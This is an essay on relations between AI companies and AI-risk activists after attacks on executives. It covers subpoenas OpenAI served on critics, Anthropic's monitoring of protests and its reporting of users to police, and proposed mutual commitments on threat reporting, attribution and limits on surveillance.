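Advocates have helped the companies most by giving them information. When Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, Stop AI warned several companies, and a campaigner against AI risk later wrote about personally calling their security teams. The companies would have had trouble getting this information on their own.

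A company can't always tell a warning from a threat. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee, carrying an envelope marked with an executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The man may have been frightened and trying to help, but the guard couldn't have known that.

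Advocates have also condemned attacks. PauseAI's code of conduct gives a strategic reason for nonviolence, and its essay *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* gives a moral one. The essay calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" and says the group avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help. It also promises that PauseAI will be respectful and act in good faith as it tries to bring citizens, politicians and industry into the discussion. Anyone can check the promise of respect against what the group and its speakers say about particular people.

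According to The Decoder (2026), a PauseAI moderator began deleting the accused man's messages after the attack, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. If the moderator had continued, outsiders could reasonably have suspected a cover-up. A group can prevent this by keeping a private copy of everything it removes.

### What companies have said and done

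On the day his home was attacked, Altman wrote in a blog post quoted by Platformer that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He welcomed good-faith criticism, asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", and wrote that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. The response was generous under the circumstances, and it gave peaceful critics a standard to hold him to.

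Altman was less conciliatory elsewhere in his response. He called a recent New Yorker article about him "incendiary" and mused about "the power of words and narratives", which the NonZero Newsletter read as suggesting that the article had helped cause the attack. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that Altman himself had spent a decade describing AI as a threat to humanity. The columnist also listed OpenAI's efforts to defeat or weaken AI laws in California and the European Union, and its support for an Illinois bill that would limit its liability.

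Companies are entitled to lobby, and opposing a bill does not break a promise to respect democracy. But the columnist argues that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. If he is right, a company that defeats every proposed restriction may make its own staff less safe, even though nothing it does would excuse an attack.

Fortune (2026) reports that after the attack commentators blamed Stop AI, journalists and Altman himself, although Stop AI says it had told the accused man that talking about violence would get him banned. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, criticised two extremes: people who promise a life of leisure and "doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that the industry must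 explain better why AI will be good for people. PauseAI rejects the word "doomer" because it thinks a pause is achievable, and listeners cannot tell who is dangerous from a word that covers both PauseAI and someone who has given up hope.

### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI had already given advocates reason to doubt that it welcomed criticism. In August 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, it demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. It served separate subpoenas on Encode, an AI safety group, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to Fortune (2025).

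OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. OpenAI had some reason to ask, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. According to the San Francisco Standard's account, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode and for Encode's communications with him and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said no such documents existed.

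The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee, and Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man brought the subpoena to his home in the evening. The Decoder reports that OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Those communications would reveal far more than who funded the group. Johnston said he would have been happy to answer if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

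Both groups worked by lawful means such as lobbying and publishing research. A subpoena can take up a lot of a one-person organisation's time and money even if it has nothing to hide. If lawful critics face this burden, they gain less from staying within the law, and an impatient activist can point to their treatment as proof that lawful methods are hopeless. Kwon's reply may be sincere, but OpenAI could have first asked both groups about their funding by letter.

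### Anthropic's monitoring of activism

In September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Much of his evidence came from Anthropic's own staff. In a podcast, one of its security managers recalled an executive's trip to a large city where activists planned a protest. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice that the organisers had brought the protest forward. Anthropic then sent the executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance.

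Another manager said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". An August advertisement for a job tracking and investigating global threats listed activism among them, alongside terrorism and crime. The advertised pay was $180,000 to $230,000 a year.

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions, but Ulaş (2026) reports in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* that the company rejects the accusations. Boguslaw quotes the company's fullest account of its methods, a statement it made to The Wall Street Journal in July: "We track concerning behavior over time through a ...". Anthropic said this helps it notice early when someone's behaviour is escalating. The Journal found that Anthropic's security team had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police.

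This evidence shows that Anthropic watches protests and keeps track of people it considers threatening, but not that it keeps files on peaceful activists. The headline of Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) overstates the evidence. Steering an executive around a protest harms nobody and lets the protest go ahead. But a company that lists activism next to terrorism in a job advertisement should expect activists to fear that it keeps such files, and it could easily have written "threats of violence" instead.

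Anthropic also reports some users of Claude to the police. In August 2026, The San Francisco Standard described a man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He told the newspaper that he wasn't serious. Anthropic reported him but, citing an internal policy, would not show the police his messages. A company may have good reason to require a court order before handing over private conversations. Without the messages, though, officers have to judge a possible threat from the company's summary, and the man has no way to correct it.

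Failing to report a possible threat can be worse than reporting a harmless remark. Mother Jones (2026) reports that some OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police to a ChatGPT user, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The police already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report might not have prevented the killings. The case had nothing to do with protests against AI, but it helps explain why a company might now report a remark that turns out to be a joke.

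Anthropic could apply to itself a standard it already sets for customers. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that Anthropic's policy forbade customers to use its AI to track a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. The day after Boguslaw's article appeared, Anthropic published a report on people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran who had used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Protecting staff from threats is a much better reason to watch people than suppressing dissent. Even so, activists could fairly ask Anthropic to say publicly which of the limits it sets for customers also apply to its own security team.

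### People with ties to both sides

Many critics of the industry used to work in it. PauseAI's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers and machine learning specialists who left the industry over the danger they saw. Futurism reported that former technology workers joined nearly 200 protesters who marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Some current employees of the companies have signed an open letter about the lack of safety oversight.

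These ties can help each side judge the other. A former employee who joins an activist group may know whom to call about a threat, and can tell her new colleagues which rumours about the company are absurd. But her old employer may suspect her of leaking secrets, and activists who have read about undercover police may suspect her of spying. She can reduce both suspicions by telling each side what she will not disclose to it.

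Money and politics cause similar confusion. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support an AI safety bill in California, so a rival could see the bill's other supporters as Anthropic's allies even if they had never spoken to the company. OpenAI's suspicions about Musk show how damaging such doubts can become. A group can address them before a company's lawyers get involved by publishing its donors and any past employment its members had in the industry. Small donors may still need anonymity, since a hostile employer could punish them.

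### Commitments the two sides could make

Any agreement would face objections from advocates' own supporters and from other people. The supporters might think the company had co-opted the advocates. Some activists already distrust safety researchers who work with the industry, and argue that those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic sped up AI without making it safe enough to justify the acceleration. Other people might think the company was paying critics not to attack it, and that the next group would threaten violence to get the same treatment.

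Advocates can strengthen the second objection without meaning to. PauseAI has warned that if people with legitimate concerns lack peaceful channels, more of them may act alone. This is plausible, and researchers and officials should hear it. But if a group says it to a company while asking for a meeting, it can sound like a threat of violence if the company refuses. Companies can avoid rewarding threats by offering peaceful critics only what they would have offered had there been no attacks, and by never improving the offer after an attack.

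The easiest commitment to start with would be to exchange contacts for reporting threats. Each company would name someone whom groups could reach at any hour, and each group would name someone in return. Groups would report specific threats and preserve the messages. Companies would use the reports only to protect people, not in lawsuits, and would pass on any threats they learned of against activists. With this arrangement, the guard in Anthropic's lobby could have called a group's contact to ask whether anyone knew the man. The arrangement would not reward threats, because a group would gain only a contact at the company. Some members would call it informing, so groups should publish its terms and limit it to threats of physical harm.

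The two sides could also agree on how to attribute attacks. Threats against AI companies have many causes. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened employees' children as punishment for a theft he blamed on the company. In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres. Neither incident is evidence that an AI-risk group was involved. A company could promise not to blame an organisation without evidence that it had helped or hidden the attacker, and activists could promise not to call an attack staged without evidence. An outsider chosen by both sides could review disputed cases within two weeks.

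An attribution rule would not make advocates look captured by the company, because they could still criticise it just as harshly. A more serious objection is that a movement might quietly benefit from attacks it had not ordered. The company can remove part of that benefit by keeping its offer unchanged after an attack, but it can't stop the attack from drawing public attention to the cause.

Limits on monitoring need more care, because a company must protect its staff. It could watch public announcements of protests and investigate threats, but promise not to infiltrate groups or keep files on people merely for attending a lawful march. Such files would rarely help. If one protester in 10,000 is dangerous, files on all 200 people at a march would have only a 2% chance of including a dangerous person. An auditor could check that the company deletes old records and publish how many people the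 company reported to the police. Boguslaw worries that if the government designates AI as critical infrastructure, companies could influence which critics federal agencies treat as threats. The limits should therefore also cover what a company tells the government.

Groups that negotiated limits on a company's surveillance of its critics might appear to have approved whatever surveillance remained. The company can avoid this by publishing the limits as its own promise, without asking anyone to sign. Doing so would not be giving in to threats, since the company could still investigate anyone who made them.

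To protect lawful protest, a company could promise not to sue or subpoena critics for speaking to journalists and legislators, and to ask simple questions by letter before going to court. Groups could give notice of marches and keep exits clear. Both sides could also agree to stay away from each other's homes, and anyone could tell at once if either side broke that promise. Delivering legal papers to Nathan Calvin's home is in no way comparable to firebombing Altman's, but lawyers can usually accept such papers at an office.

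A group that gives up protests outside executives' homes loses a lawful tactic, and its angrier members may call that surrender. The group can reply that it still protests at the office, where the company makes its decisions. Stop AI's members would still face arrest for blockades, which a company can't be expected to welcome, but the company could ask prosecutors to be lenient with people who break the law openly and peacefully. None of this would reward a threat, because people are entitled to protest lawfully whether or not anyone else has been violent.

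Regular meetings are the most open to both objections. Access flatters people, and advocates who want another invitation may soften their criticism without noticing. A company can also hold meetings for years and change nothing. Groups should therefore refuse payment and secrecy, send different people each time, and ask for written answers to questions such as whether the chief executive would pause if every competitor credibly did the same. The company should invite groups based on how they behave, not how moderate their demands are, or it will be choosing its own critics.

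When an AI company meets its critics matters as much as whom it invites. If it first agrees to talk a week after an attack, the next attacker may conclude that violence brought about the meeting. Two meetings a year on fixed dates would avoid this, provided the company didn't cancel or add any because of what someone outside the talks had done. A company that has never met its critics would do well to schedule the first meeting when there has been no recent attack.
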